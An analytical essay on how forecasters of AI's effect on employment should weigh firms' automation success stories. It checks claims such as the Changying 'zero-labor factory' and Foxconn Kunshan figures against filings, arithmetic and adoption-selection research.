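# How much weight AI forecasters should give to firm-level automation success stories

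## What an automation success story reports and what a forecaster needs

An automation success story is a public report that a production line, plant or company automated work and improved its output, quality or costs. Javelosa and Houser (2017) relayed a typical one on the World Economic Forum's website, about a phone factory in Dongguan, China, that replaced 90 percent of its workers with machines and raised productivity by 250 percent. Many such stories concern industrial robots, the reprogrammable machine arms that weld, handle and assemble parts. Companies now tell similar stories about AI systems that take over office and service work, and forecasters of AI's effect on employment have to decide how much weight to give them.

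Readers of such a story tend to conflate four questions: whether machines can do the task, what that costs compared with paying people, how fast other firms will follow, and what happens to total employment. If the Dongguan story is true, machines could do most of the work on those lines, for that product. The story is little help in estimating cost unless the company also disclosed what it spent on equipment, engineering and upkeep. It is also little help in estimating how fast other firms will follow, because it gives only the date when one firm adopted the technology and not the number of firms that considered the same machines and declined. A headcount at one site is a poor guide to total employment.

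### Levels of counting

A forecaster can count jobs on the production line, in the plant, in the company, in an industry or region, or in the whole economy. The same event may reduce the number of jobs at one level and increase it at the next.

Suppose a manufacturer installs robots on a production line with 100 workers and keeps 20 of them. The line now produces more, so the plant hires 30 people for packing, maintenance and inspection. Lower costs bring the company new orders, and it adds 100 jobs at its other sites. Competitors lose some of those orders and cut 120 jobs. Customers spend what they save on other things, which creates 90 jobs in other industries.

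| Level | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production line | 100 | 20 | −80 |
| Plant | 300 | 250 | −50 |
| Company | 1,000 | 1,050 | +50 |
| Industry | 5,000 | 4,930 | −70 |
| Economy | 100,000 | 100,020 | +20 |

These numbers are only an illustration. If other industries had added 40 jobs instead of 90, the bottom row would show a loss of 30. A journalist could still truthfully write that robots replaced 80 percent of the line's workers in the same year that the company reported a larger workforce. The company gained 50 jobs while its competitors lost 120. When an adopter grows at the expense of its competitors, which economists call business stealing, its new jobs are not net new jobs.

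A forecaster also needs to know whose workers a company's figures cover. Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, reported that its voice system completed a very high share of drive-thru orders without human intervention. According to an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), those figures referred only to intervention by restaurant staff. Workers whom Presto had hired abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of the orders. A forecaster who looked only at the restaurants would have concluded that AI had taken over work that had mostly moved to people in other countries.

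### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Most economists who study automation now use a framework associated with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their paper *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a range of tasks, each of which a firm gives either to workers or to machines. Automation moves some tasks from workers to machines, which lowers demand for labor (the displacement effect). If the machines also lower costs, prices can fall and output can expand, which raises demand for labor in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Firms may also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as programming or maintaining the machines, and labor gains as a result (the reinstatement effect).

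If a product needs ten hours of labor per unit and machines take over four of them, the firm must sell 67 percent more units to keep total hours level, since ten divided by six is about 1.67. If the machines also create one hour of new work per unit, the required increase drops to 43 percent. When machines take over a share *s* of the labor in each unit and create no new tasks, output has to grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep hours level. The required growth is demanding when *s* is 40 percent, and at 90 percent output would have to reach ten times its old level.

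On the production line, the displacement effect usually outweighs the productivity effect. But the productivity effect spreads much further, beyond what anyone in the factory can observe. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* that lower prices can raise employment in the same sector or in quite different ones, provided consumers respond by buying much more.

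The size of the cost saving matters a great deal, and success stories often leave it out. A machine that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces displaces just as many of them as a machine that halves the cost, but it leaves almost nothing to pass on in lower prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save so little "so-so technologies". A spectacular result is harder to interpret, because a very large fall in cost is a reason to expect both wider adoption, and so more displacement, and a stronger productivity effect. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a 2026 paper that models when an organization will hand work to AI, also accepts that one cannot infer the net effect on employment and wages from a machine's productivity alone.

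The gains don't necessarily make up for the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. They used industry-level data, which include both competitors' losses and expanding firms' hiring; a single company's figures would not have been enough for this analysis.

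A forecaster who scales up from one factory's report could overestimate or underestimate net job losses. *AI and the Economy* (2026) separates job losses inside existing firms from jobs that arise in new firms, industries and occupations, and a report from an existing factory can cover only the losses. The new jobs are hard to quantify, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues knew of no academic work that tried systematically to predict new occupations. The factory's report also leaves out the jobs that competitors cut.

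### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

"Productivity" in a success story nearly always means output per worker. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines labor productivity as real output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with the combined measured inputs of labor, capital, energy, materials and purchased services.

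The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the difference with two companies that each dig a mile of trench a day. The first employs ten people who dig by hand. The second employs two people and uses an excavator that costs as much as eight more employees would. Labor productivity is five times as high at the second company, but TFP is the same because both companies spend the same amount per mile. If the first company switched to the excavator, it could accurately announce that output per worker had quintupled. But it would have cut eight jobs without making the trench any cheaper, so customers would have no reason to order more, which makes the excavator in effect a so-so technology.

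The Bureau also gives a formula that links the two measures:

growth in labor productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour) + (labor's share of costs × growth in labor composition)

Labor composition means the skill and experience of the people working. If a plant's output per hour rises 12 percent while its capital per hour rises 30 percent, capital's share is 0.4 and the workforce is otherwise unchanged, then the extra capital accounts for the entire gain and TFP has not changed. Labor composition also raises output per hour if a plant lays off its least experienced workers first. Schneider (2024), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, says robots can raise labor productivity through more capital per hour, better processes with fewer errors, and a more skilled workforce. The Bureau's list of possible causes also includes better management and economies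 of scale, which don't require robots. Managers who reorganize a plant while they install machines may credit the machines with the whole improvement.

Purchased services are easy to miss. When a company replaces its own staff with a contractor's, its output per employee rises even though it has automated nothing. TFP, properly measured, includes the contractor's bill as an input.

Output per worker can also rise while total output falls. If automation takes a plant from 100 workers making 1,000 units a month to 10 workers making 350, labor productivity rises by 250 percent but output falls by about two thirds. If output had instead risen by 250 percent, the 10 workers would be making 3,500 units, and labor productivity would be 35 times its old level. English-language accounts of the Dongguan claim differ on which measure rose. Javelosa and Houser wrote of productivity, while IEEE Spectrum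 wrote of production.

### Grades of evidence

How thoroughly such a figure has been checked depends on its source. A private company's press statement may have had no outside check. Nate, a shopping app, told investors that it used AI to complete online purchases. The US Department of Justice charged its chief executive with fraud, alleging that the real automation rate was effectively zero percent and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center made the purchases by hand. It also alleged that most of Nate's employees did not know this.

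An official who repeats a company's figure often hasn't measured it independently. IEEE Spectrum took the Dongguan figures from the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper, and warned its readers to notice the attribution. Officials sometimes hold inspection or subsidy records, which are better evidence than their statements when published.

Regulated filings are better evidence, mainly because companies and their executives can face penalties for false statements in them. In the United States, the SEC's *Subpart 229.100* requires public companies to describe their human capital resources, including the number of people they employ, to the extent that this is material to understanding the business as a whole. This usually produces a company-level figure, so a company with 50,000 employees can automate a line of 100 without having to mention it in the filing. The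 rule is also fairly new and may not last. The SEC adopted it in August 2020 by three votes to two, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Five Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures*. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026) lists it among the provisions that the agency could revisit as it considers cutting disclosure requirements.

The headcount in an annual report is a regulated disclosure, but it is not audited. The auditor's report covers the financial statements. Under *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* (2017), a standard from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, auditors read the other information in the document and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with those statements, but they don't have to corroborate it. An auditor who signs off on the accounts has therefore not tested any claim about automation. A lower headcount could equally result from the sale of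 a division, a bad year or a switch to contractors.

The threat of penalties probably deters false statements in filings, but it did not keep Presto's from reaching investors. The company's registration statements described its product as eliminating human order taking, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). The SEC found that the original version of Presto's own technology needed a human agent for every order, and that in a more advanced pilot version agents entered about 70 percent of orders from June 2023 through at least December. The SEC (2025) announced settled charges in January 2025, four months after Presto's Nasdaq listing ended.

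Administrative firm data come from the tax, social insurance and statistical records that governments require firms to supply. They are especially useful because they include firms that automated without publicizing it, firms that automated and failed, and firms that did not automate. They measure employment, wages and sales well, but they rarely identify the task that a machine took over, and researchers often get them years late.

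An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal data can test its automation claim directly. At Nate, the evaluator would have needed the dashboard of automation rates, which prosecutors allege the chief executive restricted access to. Such an evaluation is limited because it covers only one company, usually one that agreed to give the evaluator access.

Filings, administrative records and evaluations by outsiders with internal access can all be called checked evidence, though the checks are quite different. An evaluator's finding that software handles 80 percent of a firm's support calls may be sound and still be the wrong evidence for a forecast of national employment.

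### Forecasting targets

Forecasts of labor displacement aim at different quantities, and a story can be informative about one and nearly useless for another.

*Jobs lost by a date* is the target the public cares about most and forecasters most often leave vague. A forecaster needs to specify the deadline, the level at which jobs are counted (such as the firm or the whole economy), and whether losses are gross (every job that machines displace) or net (after the productivity effect and new tasks have added jobs back). The forecast also needs a baseline, since employment in an occupation may already be shrinking.

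The *share of tasks automated* is closer to what a success story describes, but estimates depend heavily on the unit of analysis. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites work by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, in which estimates of high automation risk fell to 9–14 percent across OECD countries once they examined the varied tasks within each occupation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize the usual measures of AI exposure because they assess whether automation is feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely and how fast it is. The share of everyone's working time that machines have actually taken over is a better target for a forecast that someone can later score. Presto publicized "non-intervention" rates of 95 percent, but when the human agents abroad are counted, the share of orders that no human entered in the pilot version was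 nearer 30 percent.

*Speed of adoption* is the share of firms that use the technology by a given date or, better, the share of workers those firms employ. It connects the other two. Suppose an occupation employs a million people, AI can do the tasks that fill 40 percent of their working time, and firms that employ a quarter of them adopt it fully by 2030. The displacement effect is then 100,000 full-time jobs. If extra output and new tasks restore 60,000, the net loss is 40,000.

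If a convincing success story persuades the forecaster to raise the 40 percent to 50, gross displacement rises to 125,000. (How far the story should move the estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the story is if the higher figure is right, divided by how probable it is if the lower one is.) But if firms with only 5 percent of the workers adopt by 2030, gross displacement is 25,000 even at the higher figure. One adopter's results are weak evidence about which adoption rate to expect.

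## Publicized factory claims checked against later records

The Dongguan factory that reportedly replaced 90 percent of its workers belongs to Changying Precision Technology, also called Everwin in English. The company is listed on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, so a forecaster can compare what its managers told reporters in 2015 with what it has published since.

### The Changying claim and its arithmetic

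On May 5, 2015, *Robots go it alone at factory with no assembly workers* (Zheng, 2015), published in China Daily, described a "zero-labor factory" that Changying was still building. More than 100 robots were in place. The chairman, Chen Qixing, said the first phase would use 1,000, all running "in the coming months". The plant would then need fewer than 200 technicians and managers, compared with more than 2,000 workers without robots.

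The company had never hired those 2,000 workers, so it could not have laid them off. Zheng tied the project to a labor shortage. The provincial labor department put the shortage at 600,000 to 800,000 workers in Guangdong, and it exceeded 100,000 in Dongguan alone. Using a machine for a job the company can't fill still lowers demand for labor, but it doesn't put anyone out of work that year.

Ten weeks later, the People's Daily's *First unmanned factory takes shape in Dongguan City* (2015) described a workshop already in operation, where 60 robot arms on ten lines polished phone parts. The general manager, Luo Weiqiang, said the process had needed 650 workers a few months earlier, 60 remained, and the number would fall to 20. Monthly capacity per person had risen from more than 8,000 pieces to 21,000, and the defect rate had dropped from over 25 percent to less than 5 percent. Chen still expected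 to have 1,000 robots, but within two years rather than months. He now spoke of robots doing 80 percent of the process and no longer mentioned a 90 percent cut in front-line workers.

Going from 8,000 to 21,000 pieces per person per month is a rise of 162.5 percent. Later versions give 250 percent, probably because somebody saw that the new rate was 262.5 percent of the old one and took that for the size of the increase, as IEEE Spectrum did when it reported an increase "of over 250 percent". A more charitable explanation is that the figure counts only good pieces. Monthly output per person then rose from 6,000 to 19,950, or 232.5 percent, and defect rates of 28 and 4 percent would make the rise exactly 250 percent. But the People's Daily made no such calculation, and confusing "percent of" with "percent more" is very common.

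The headcounts are a bigger problem. At 8,000 pieces each per month, 650 people make 5.2 million, while 60 people at 21,000 each make 1.26 million. If both pairs of figures describe the same lines, Changying cut nine tenths of its polishers and lost three quarters of its output. Even with the lower defect rate, the number of good pieces would have fallen from 3.9 million to about 1.2 million a month. To keep polishing 5.2 million pieces, each of the 60 would have had to polish about 86,700, more than ten times the old rate.

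The same check works for any story that gives both a change in headcount and a gain in output per worker. The new headcount as a share of the old, multiplied by the new output per worker as a multiple of the old, gives the new total output as a share of the old. Here that is 0.092 × 2.625, or 0.24, which would mean output fell to 24 percent of its former level. Managers don't usually publicize a drop like that, so at least one of the figures probably refers to something other than what readers assumed.

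| Assumption | Workers before | Workers after | Pieces a month before | Pieces a month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both published headcounts are right | 650 | 60 | 5.20 million | 1.26 million |
| 650 workers at the start, output constant | 650 | 248 | 5.20 million | 5.20 million |
| 60 workers at the end, output constant | 158 | 60 | 1.26 million | 1.26 million |
| 590 jobs lost, output constant | 953 | 363 | 7.62 million | 7.62 million |

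Whatever the starting levels, a 162.5 percent rise in output per person means a 62 percent cut in the workforce if total output stayed constant, and a smaller cut if it grew.

The last row would fit if "per person" covered a larger workforce than the polishers, such as everyone in the building. The third row would fit if the 650 were hypothetical, like the 2,000 workers in May, and meant the number of people Changying would have needed to reach some planned volume by hand. The two rates may also have come from different months or different products.

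Luo's claim that one robot arm could replace six to eight workers also supports the second row. At that rate, sixty arms would replace 360 to 480 people and leave 170 to 290 of the original 650, a range that includes 248. The productivity and robot figures are therefore consistent, but the figure of 60 workers does not fit with them. Three people on each of ten lines, in two shifts, also comes to 60, so Luo may have counted only the people who attend the lines and left out another 190 or so who load, inspect, repair and move the parts. This is a guess, but it would explain the discrepancy without anyone having lied, and it would mean the workforce was cut by 62 percent rather than 91 percent.

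The number of workers each robot replaces, which a forecaster might be tempted to reuse, is just as unstable. The May plan implies 1.8 workers per robot (1,000 robots in place of some 1,800 people), Luo's remark gives six to eight, and the July headcounts give 9.8. All these figures came from two managers of one company within ten weeks.

### How the claim traveled

Other outlets soon repeated the story. The Indian newspaper Business Standard published a version that credited the People's Daily, and TechRepublic's *Chinese factory replaces 90% of humans with robots, production soars* presented a per-person rate as a surge in production. IEEE Spectrum, despite its doubts, extrapolated from the account. It reasoned that nearly a million people would lose their jobs if each of the 1,000 to 1,500 similar projects that Dongguan planned were as large as this one.

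At 590 jobs per project, 1,500 projects come to 885,000 jobs. At 402, the number implied by the second row of the table, they come to 603,000. Ambiguity about who counted as a worker in one polishing workshop therefore changes the citywide estimate by about 280,000 jobs. Both estimates also depend on the other projects being as big and on companies completing them.

The claim resurfaced in February 2017. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Robot workforce sees huge gains in quality, productivity* (2017), a trade-press item, repeated it from a website called Monetary Watch, including the 250 percent figure, without indicating that the events were old. ZME Science also drew on Monetary Watch. Vision Systems Design's *Chinese manufacturing company replaces 90% of employees with robots* referred readers to ZME Science and said the robots made almost three times as many pieces as before, which would be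 true only if the number of workers had stayed the same.

Javelosa and Houser's version, the World Economic Forum's *This company replaced 90% of its workforce with machines. Here's what happened*, presented the 19-month-old claim as the latest evidence and also widened it. In the 2015 version, the 650 people worked on polishing in one workshop. According to the article, the factory had needed 650 people "to produce mobile phones", and only 60 were "still employed by the company". The article also changed three workers on each line to three in total. Its photograph showed a Honda humanoid robot at a demonstration in Belgium.

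In early 2017, someone researching factory automation could have found half a dozen articles from several countries that gave the same numbers. Luo and Chen were the only sources for any of them, so for a forecaster the articles count as one observation, though they could easily have been mistaken for corroboration.

### What Changying reported later

On September 1, 2015, less than two months after the People's Daily article, Changying (长盈精密) published a recruitment notice for graduate trainees, *诚聘储备干部* (2015), which gave its workforce as more than 16,000. A recruitment notice is a weaker source than a filing, because companies like to look big to applicants, but this one would have to overstate the workforce by a factor of more than 200 to fit the claim that 60 people still worked there. The 590 jobs on the polishing lines were less than 4 percent of the stated total.

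长盈精密 had 29,805 employees at the end of 2024, including 18,671 production workers and 8,791 technical staff, according to its annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025). The company also reported 8,791 research and development employees, 7,296 of whom had no bachelor's degree, so some may well work close to the production lines. Direct labor made up 21 percent of the cost of producing electronic components. Spending on it rose 11 percent during the year, while the number of components rose 9 percent.

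The workforce did not grow steadily in between. In a brochure for students graduating in 2023, 长盈精密 reported more than 40,000 employees and 2021 revenue of 11.05 billion yuan. In 2024 it had roughly 10,000 fewer people and revenue of 16.93 billion yuan. Automation may explain part of the rise in revenue per employee, but the company's products had also changed. Parts for electric cars and batteries brought in 31 percent of revenue in 2024. Materials account for 70 percent of the cost of making these parts and direct labor for only 13 percent, so revenue per employee rises as this business expands, even if no machine replaces anybody.

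Orders explain much of the earlier growth. Changying's revenue rose from 2.35 billion yuan in 2014 to 6.12 billion in 2016. A stockbroker's note, *员工持股增信心，材料处理航母扬帆起航* (2017), attributed the boom in the company's metal phone casings to surging shipments by Huawei, Oppo and Vivo and to the spread of metal cases. Robots may have helped Changying fill those orders when hiring was hard, but they did not create the demand for metal phones.

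The company's workforce grew by more than 80 percent between 2015 and 2024, which is enough to reject the 2017 headline that it had replaced 90 percent of its workers. The company's totals can't confirm or refute what Luo said about his polishing lines, because they would look much the same even if the robots had broken down within a year. Checking his claim would require staffing and output figures by line for 2014 to 2016.

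The 1,000-robot plant is harder to trace. In the 2015 notice, the company told applicants it was building a 900 mu (60 hectare) site at Songshan Lake in Dongguan. Its brochure for 2023 graduates lists a plant in the same district, a Dongguan contact for applicants, and openings for technicians and trainee production managers, some on a two-shift schedule. So the company was still recruiting for production years after the plan. It is unclear whether any building on the site ever ran with 1,000 robots and fewer than 200 staff.

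Changying also had a commercial interest in automation. Its 2015 notice listed automation equipment among its products and told applicants that national, provincial and city leaders had repeatedly toured its unmanned workshop and that the media had covered it widely. *长盈精密*, another broker's note, published by 东吴证券 in April 2017, described a planned joint venture with the Chinese arm of Yaskawa, a Japanese robot maker. Changying was to own 65 percent of the new company, Guangdong Tianji Robot. The robot business stayed small. In 2024, robots and related equipment brought 长盈精密 29 million yuan, or 0.17 percent of its revenue. That year it also sold part of its stake in Tianji's parent company and became a minority owner.

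### Foxconn in Kunshan

In May 2016 the South China Morning Post reported a far larger claim from Kunshan, a manufacturing city near Shanghai. Xu Yulian, the local head of publicity, told the newspaper that a Foxconn factory had reduced its workforce from 110,000 to 50,000 thanks to robots. Foxconn, whose parent company is Hon Hai of Taiwan, assembles iPhones and other electronics. The BBC and many other outlets then reported in headlines that robots had replaced 60,000 workers.

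Foxconn told the BBC that it was automating many manufacturing tasks, denied that this meant long-term job losses, and said it expected to keep a significant workforce in China. The statement, as the BBC quoted it, included no headcount for Kunshan, so the figures come from a publicity official who did not run the factory.

At Luo's rate of six to eight workers per arm, Foxconn would have needed 7,500 to 10,000 robots to replace 60,000 people. In 2011 its chairman, Terry Gou, had said that the company would have a million robots within three years, but in late 2016 a Foxconn manager put the number in its Chinese factories at about 40,000. Kunshan would then have had about a fifth to a quarter of those robots, though it had only around a tenth of the group's workers. That isn't impossible, especially if Foxconn also used other kinds of machines, but it is a reason to look for other causes.

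Falling orders are an obvious alternative explanation for the drop in headcount. In April 2016, a month before Xu's statement, Apple reported the first fall in iPhone sales since the phone's launch. Hon Hai's revenue also fell in 2016, its first decline since going public in 1991. Relocation is another possible explanation, because Foxconn had spent several years moving production inland to cities such as Zhengzhou and Chengdu, where wages were lower and local governments courted it. The timing of the headcounts matters too, because electronics assemblers hire large numbers of temporary workers before the autumn product launches and let them go afterwards. Press accounts of Xu's statement gave no dates for the two headcounts. If the 110,000 was an autumn peak and the 50,000 a spring count, part of the drop would have reversed by September.

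Foxconn's total workforce did shrink in the long run, from more than a million people in the early 2010s to the roughly 830,000 that Hon Hai reported for 2021 and 620,000 for 2023. This is some evidence against dismissing the 2016 Kunshan story as pure publicity, because heavy automation could cause such a decline. Losing orders could too, and during those years Luxshare, a Chinese competitor, took over some of the assembly work for Apple. We can't tell from Hon Hai's total how many jobs were automated and how many moved to other employers.

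### Automation that companies reversed

A forecaster cannot be sure what happened at Changying and Foxconn. In other cases, the company later said, or plainly showed, that it had automated too much.

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment under Roger Smith, its chairman from 1981 to 1990. Like Changying, it went into the robot business, forming the joint venture GMF Robotics with the Japanese company Fanuc in 1982. GM's showcase was the Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. Press accounts from the time describe painting robots that sprayed one another and production lines that stood still while engineers looked for software faults. In 1986 GM cut back its robot orders, and GMF laid off staff.

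In 1984, GM and Toyota reopened a GM factory in Fremont, California, as NUMMI. Toyota ran it with many of the old plant's workers and fairly ordinary machinery. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reported that NUMMI needed 19 hours of labor to assemble a car, against 31 at GM's conventional plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. Better organization had cut labor per car by almost 40 percent with little new automation.

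NUMMI closed in 2010, and Tesla bought the factory. Elon Musk wanted to build the Model 3 there on a line so automated that he compared it to an alien warship. Tesla planned to make 5,000 of the cars a week by the end of 2017, but it made 2,425 in the whole fourth quarter. In April 2018 Musk told CBS that the company had torn out a complex network of conveyor belts because it didn't work, and he wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". A few weeks later Tesla told its shareholders that it had gone back to manual or partly manual work for some steps, though it still meant to automate them eventually. It built another assembly line in a large tent beside the factory and reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June 2018.

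Tesla's annual filings show about 37,500 employees at the end of 2017 and 48,800 a year later. These totals include showrooms, service centers and the solar business, so they don't measure how many people replaced robots at Fremont. But Tesla did reach its target during a year of heavy hiring. A forecaster who in 2016 took Musk's plan as evidence that car workers' jobs would decline would have been wrong about the direction for at least two years. This was mostly because the machines couldn't reliably do some of the jobs, such as handling soft or flexible parts.

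Adidas opened highly automated "Speedfactories" in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta, with around 160 jobs at each, and planned to make about a million pairs of shoes a year at the two sites together. Commentators took them as a sign that robots would bring shoemaking back from Asia. On November 11, 2019, Adidas announced that it would end production at both by April 2020 and use the technology at two of its Asian suppliers instead, which it said would be more economical and flexible. The machines did make shoes, so they were valid evidence for a forecast of what robots can do. But Adidas already made more than 400 million pairs a year, nearly all at Asian suppliers, so even at full production the Speedfactories would have supplied only about a quarter of one percent of its shoes.

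These companies could hardly hide a reversal, because shareholders and reporters were watching all of them. A small manufacturer that switches off a disappointing robot line, however, has little reason to tell anyone.

### Dark factories, 2024 to 2026

The newest stories of this kind are about Chinese "dark factories", which supposedly need so few people that the lights can stay off. Journalists and visiting executives often mention Xiaomi, Gree and Chang'an. The companies usually talk about robots, floor space and production rates, and less often about how many people work at the whole site, including maintenance, logistics and packing staff and contractors' employees.

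In July 2024, Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, presented a new smartphone factory in Beijing's Changping district. It had cost 2.4 billion yuan, ran around the clock and could make ten million phones a year. In some retellings, it makes a phone every second. That rate would produce 31.5 million phones a year, about three times the capacity Lei announced, so this figure too seems to have grown as people repeated it.

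Xiaomi shipped about 169 million phones in 2024, so its Changping factory could have made at most 6 percent of them. Contract manufacturers assemble most of the others, and their workers aren't included in Xiaomi's headcount. Xiaomi reported about 43,700 employees at the end of 2024, some 10,000 more than a year before, as it expanded into cars. It describes the key processes at its car factory in Beijing as fully automated, with more than 700 robots. When demand exceeded production in June 2024, it added a second shift there. Only people work in shifts, so a good part of the car factory's output must still have depended on them. These records don't include a headcount for Changping, so the claim that the phone factory needs almost no workers remains untested.

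Gree, which makes air conditioners in Zhuhai, comes closer to showing the job losses one would expect from dark factories. Its annual reports show nearly 89,000 employees at the end of 2019 and a little over 72,000 at the end of 2022, a fall of almost a fifth. Revenue fell about 5 percent over that period, so weaker sales may account for some of the lost jobs but probably not most of them. Automation plausibly explains much of the rest. Still, 72,000 is a large workforce for a company that advertises lights-out workshops, and Gree also sells robots and machine tools.

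According to Chinese press reports, the carmaker Chang'an has a new plant in Chongqing, its home city, with more than 1,400 robots that finishes a car every 60 seconds. The plant's planned capacity is 280,000 cars a year. At one car a minute, that takes about 4,670 hours, or two eight-hour shifts a day for 292 days. That schedule is normal for a car factory with people on its assembly line. If the plant could run without workers, Chang'an could use it for about 4,000 more hours a year.

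## Which factories automate and which get reported

Xiaomi, Gree and Chang'an are very large companies, and foreign readers heard about their factories because they sounded remarkable. Certain firms, often the larger and more productive ones, tend to automate first, which is called selection into adoption. There is also selection into publicity, because companies and reporters tend to announce unusually good results while other results stay unknown.

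Selection into adoption and selection into publicity bias success stories in different ways. Selection into adoption leads readers to credit the machines with advantages the company already had, even with a complete and honest list of every automated factory. Selection into publicity makes the reported factories unrepresentative of automated factories in general, even if someone has measured the machines' effect perfectly at each one. A good comparison group reduces the first bias and a full list of adopters removes the second, but success stories rarely come with either.

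### Plants that adopt robots

The most detailed evidence on which plants adopt robots comes from Germany. For *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2023) added questions about robots to the 2019 round of a representative yearly survey of employers, and 15,307 plants answered. Only 8.2 percent of manufacturing plants had any robots in 2018, though these plants employed about 30 percent of manufacturing workers. The top 5 percent of robot-using plants owned just over half of all the robots.

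Deng and colleagues studied which 2014 characteristics of German plants without robots predicted installing them between 2015 and 2018. 184 plants adopted robots, and the average probability of adopting was about 2.5 percent. Other things equal, a plant with five times as many employees was 1.3 percentage points more likely to adopt, and an exporter was 3 points more likely. A plant whose share of university graduates was 19 points higher was 0.6 points less likely, probably because robots are worse at graduates' tasks. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found similar predictors in Spain. Productivity in 2014 was a weak predictor in Germany, and total factor productivity had no clear relationship with later adoption once Deng and colleagues controlled for size.

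In Portugal, firms that adopted automation were already more productive than those that did not. *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups* (Tiedtke, 2025) combines administrative records on nearly all private non-financial firms from 2004 to 2021 and identifies adopters by their imports of automation equipment. In the year before their largest purchase, adopters averaged 52 employees, compared with 28 at non-adopting importers in the same industry and year. Adopters' labor productivity was 35 percent higher, and 46 percent of them exported, compared with 32 percent of the non-adopting importers. Robots were a small part of the equipment, which also included numerically controlled machine tools and a lot of data-processing hardware, so these figures describe automation in a broad sense.

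US plants with robots are also larger on average. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* that 9.8 percent of plants had robots in 2018 and that these plants had 22.5 percent of manufacturing employment. A plant's size predicted robot use far better than its age. At the firm level, *Automation and the Workforce* found, from a survey of more than 300,000 US firms, that young firms were more likely to adopt automation technologies.

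AI use also rises with firm size. The European figures below come from Science|Business' *A quarter of EU’s large companies use robots* (2019) and The Brussels Times' *EU SMEs climb in 2025, but AI adoption exposes a stark divide*, and the US figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

| Technology | Large firms | Medium firms | Small firms |
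|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, EU, 2018 | over 25% | 12% | 5% |
| AI, EU, 2025 | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| AI, US, early 2026 | 37% (250 or more employees) | 32% (100 to 249) | under 20% (1 to 4) |

Firm size affects how hours worked change after automation, as well as the chance of adopting it. Tiedtke found that total hours rose after automation at small Portuguese firms and fell at large ones. The simple average was positive because small firms are far more numerous, but weighting firms by their hours gave an average decline of 17 percent. A forecaster who applied a large manufacturer's experience to small workshops could therefore get even the direction of the change wrong. The overrepresentation of large firms in the press is less of a problem for forecasts of total employment, because large firms employ many of the workers.

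### Growth that was already coming

Suppose an exporter's output has been growing by 6 percent a year because a foreign customer keeps ordering more. The plant installs robots, and two years later its output is 12 percent higher. An analyst who compares output before and after would credit the robots with all of this growth, though the plant might have filled the same orders by hiring. Comparing it with an average plant in its industry, which grew by 1 percent a year, doesn't help much. The analyst would still credit the robots with about 10 percentage points, because the average plant didn't have that customer.

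The plant may also have bought robots because of the orders. Changying automated during a boom in metal phone casings. Economists who studied French robot importers found that rising demand led firms both to hire and to buy robots.

In the German data, much of adopters' apparent advantage seems to come from the kind of plant they are. In 2018, value added per worker was about 74 percent higher at plants with robots than at plants without. When Deng and colleagues compared plants in the same industry and state, the difference fell to 36 percent, and when they also held size constant, it fell to 13 percent. Among manufacturing plants alone, it was 6 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, if robots helped a plant grow, holding its 2018 size constant removes part of their effect.

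Tiedtke addressed this by comparing adopters with firms that had not yet automated but later did, which are likely to be similar in ambition, management and access to credit. The comparison can still mislead if a firm automated in 2008 because a big order arrived that year. Later adopters whose big orders hadn't yet arrived are a poor guide to what that firm would have done without the machines. Tiedtke checked whether the groups were on similar paths before automation, which would reveal a gradual build-up in orders but not a sudden jump.

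### Results that reach the press

Automation looks much less dramatic in a representative survey of U.S. businesses than in the success stories. *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) reports that 9.5 percent of businesses that used robots said the robots had increased their number of workers between 2020 and 2022, and 8.1 percent said the robots had reduced it. The most common answer was no overall change. Yet about half of the robot users said they had adopted them to automate tasks that people did.

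A factory that replaces 90 percent of its workers is an extreme case within that 8.1 percent. The survey misses some displacement because its questions covered the whole business rather than the automated line. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found AI-related decreases in employment at only 2 percent of US firms, though they were more likely at firms that used AI in more of their business functions.

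The closest measurements of how far published success stories exceed ordinary results come from business software, whose vendors profile satisfied customers on their websites. In 2002 Nucleus Research, which specializes in calculating returns on software, contacted all 66 customers profiled on Siebel Systems' site. The Register's *Siebel reference sites give poor references* (2002) reported that 23 agreed to interviews and that 61 percent of those did not believe they had earned a positive return. Many were the same people Siebel had quoted.

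Siebel replied that 23 customers out of 3,500 were too few to take seriously and that its own surveys found payback within 12 months. The sample size is a reasonable objection to a claim about all 3,500 customers, but the interviews were a check on 66 published stories, and 23 is about a third of those. The greater uncertainty is about the 43 customers who gave no interview. The share of stories from customers who saw no positive return is 21 percent (14 of 66) if all 43 earned one, and 86 percent if none did.

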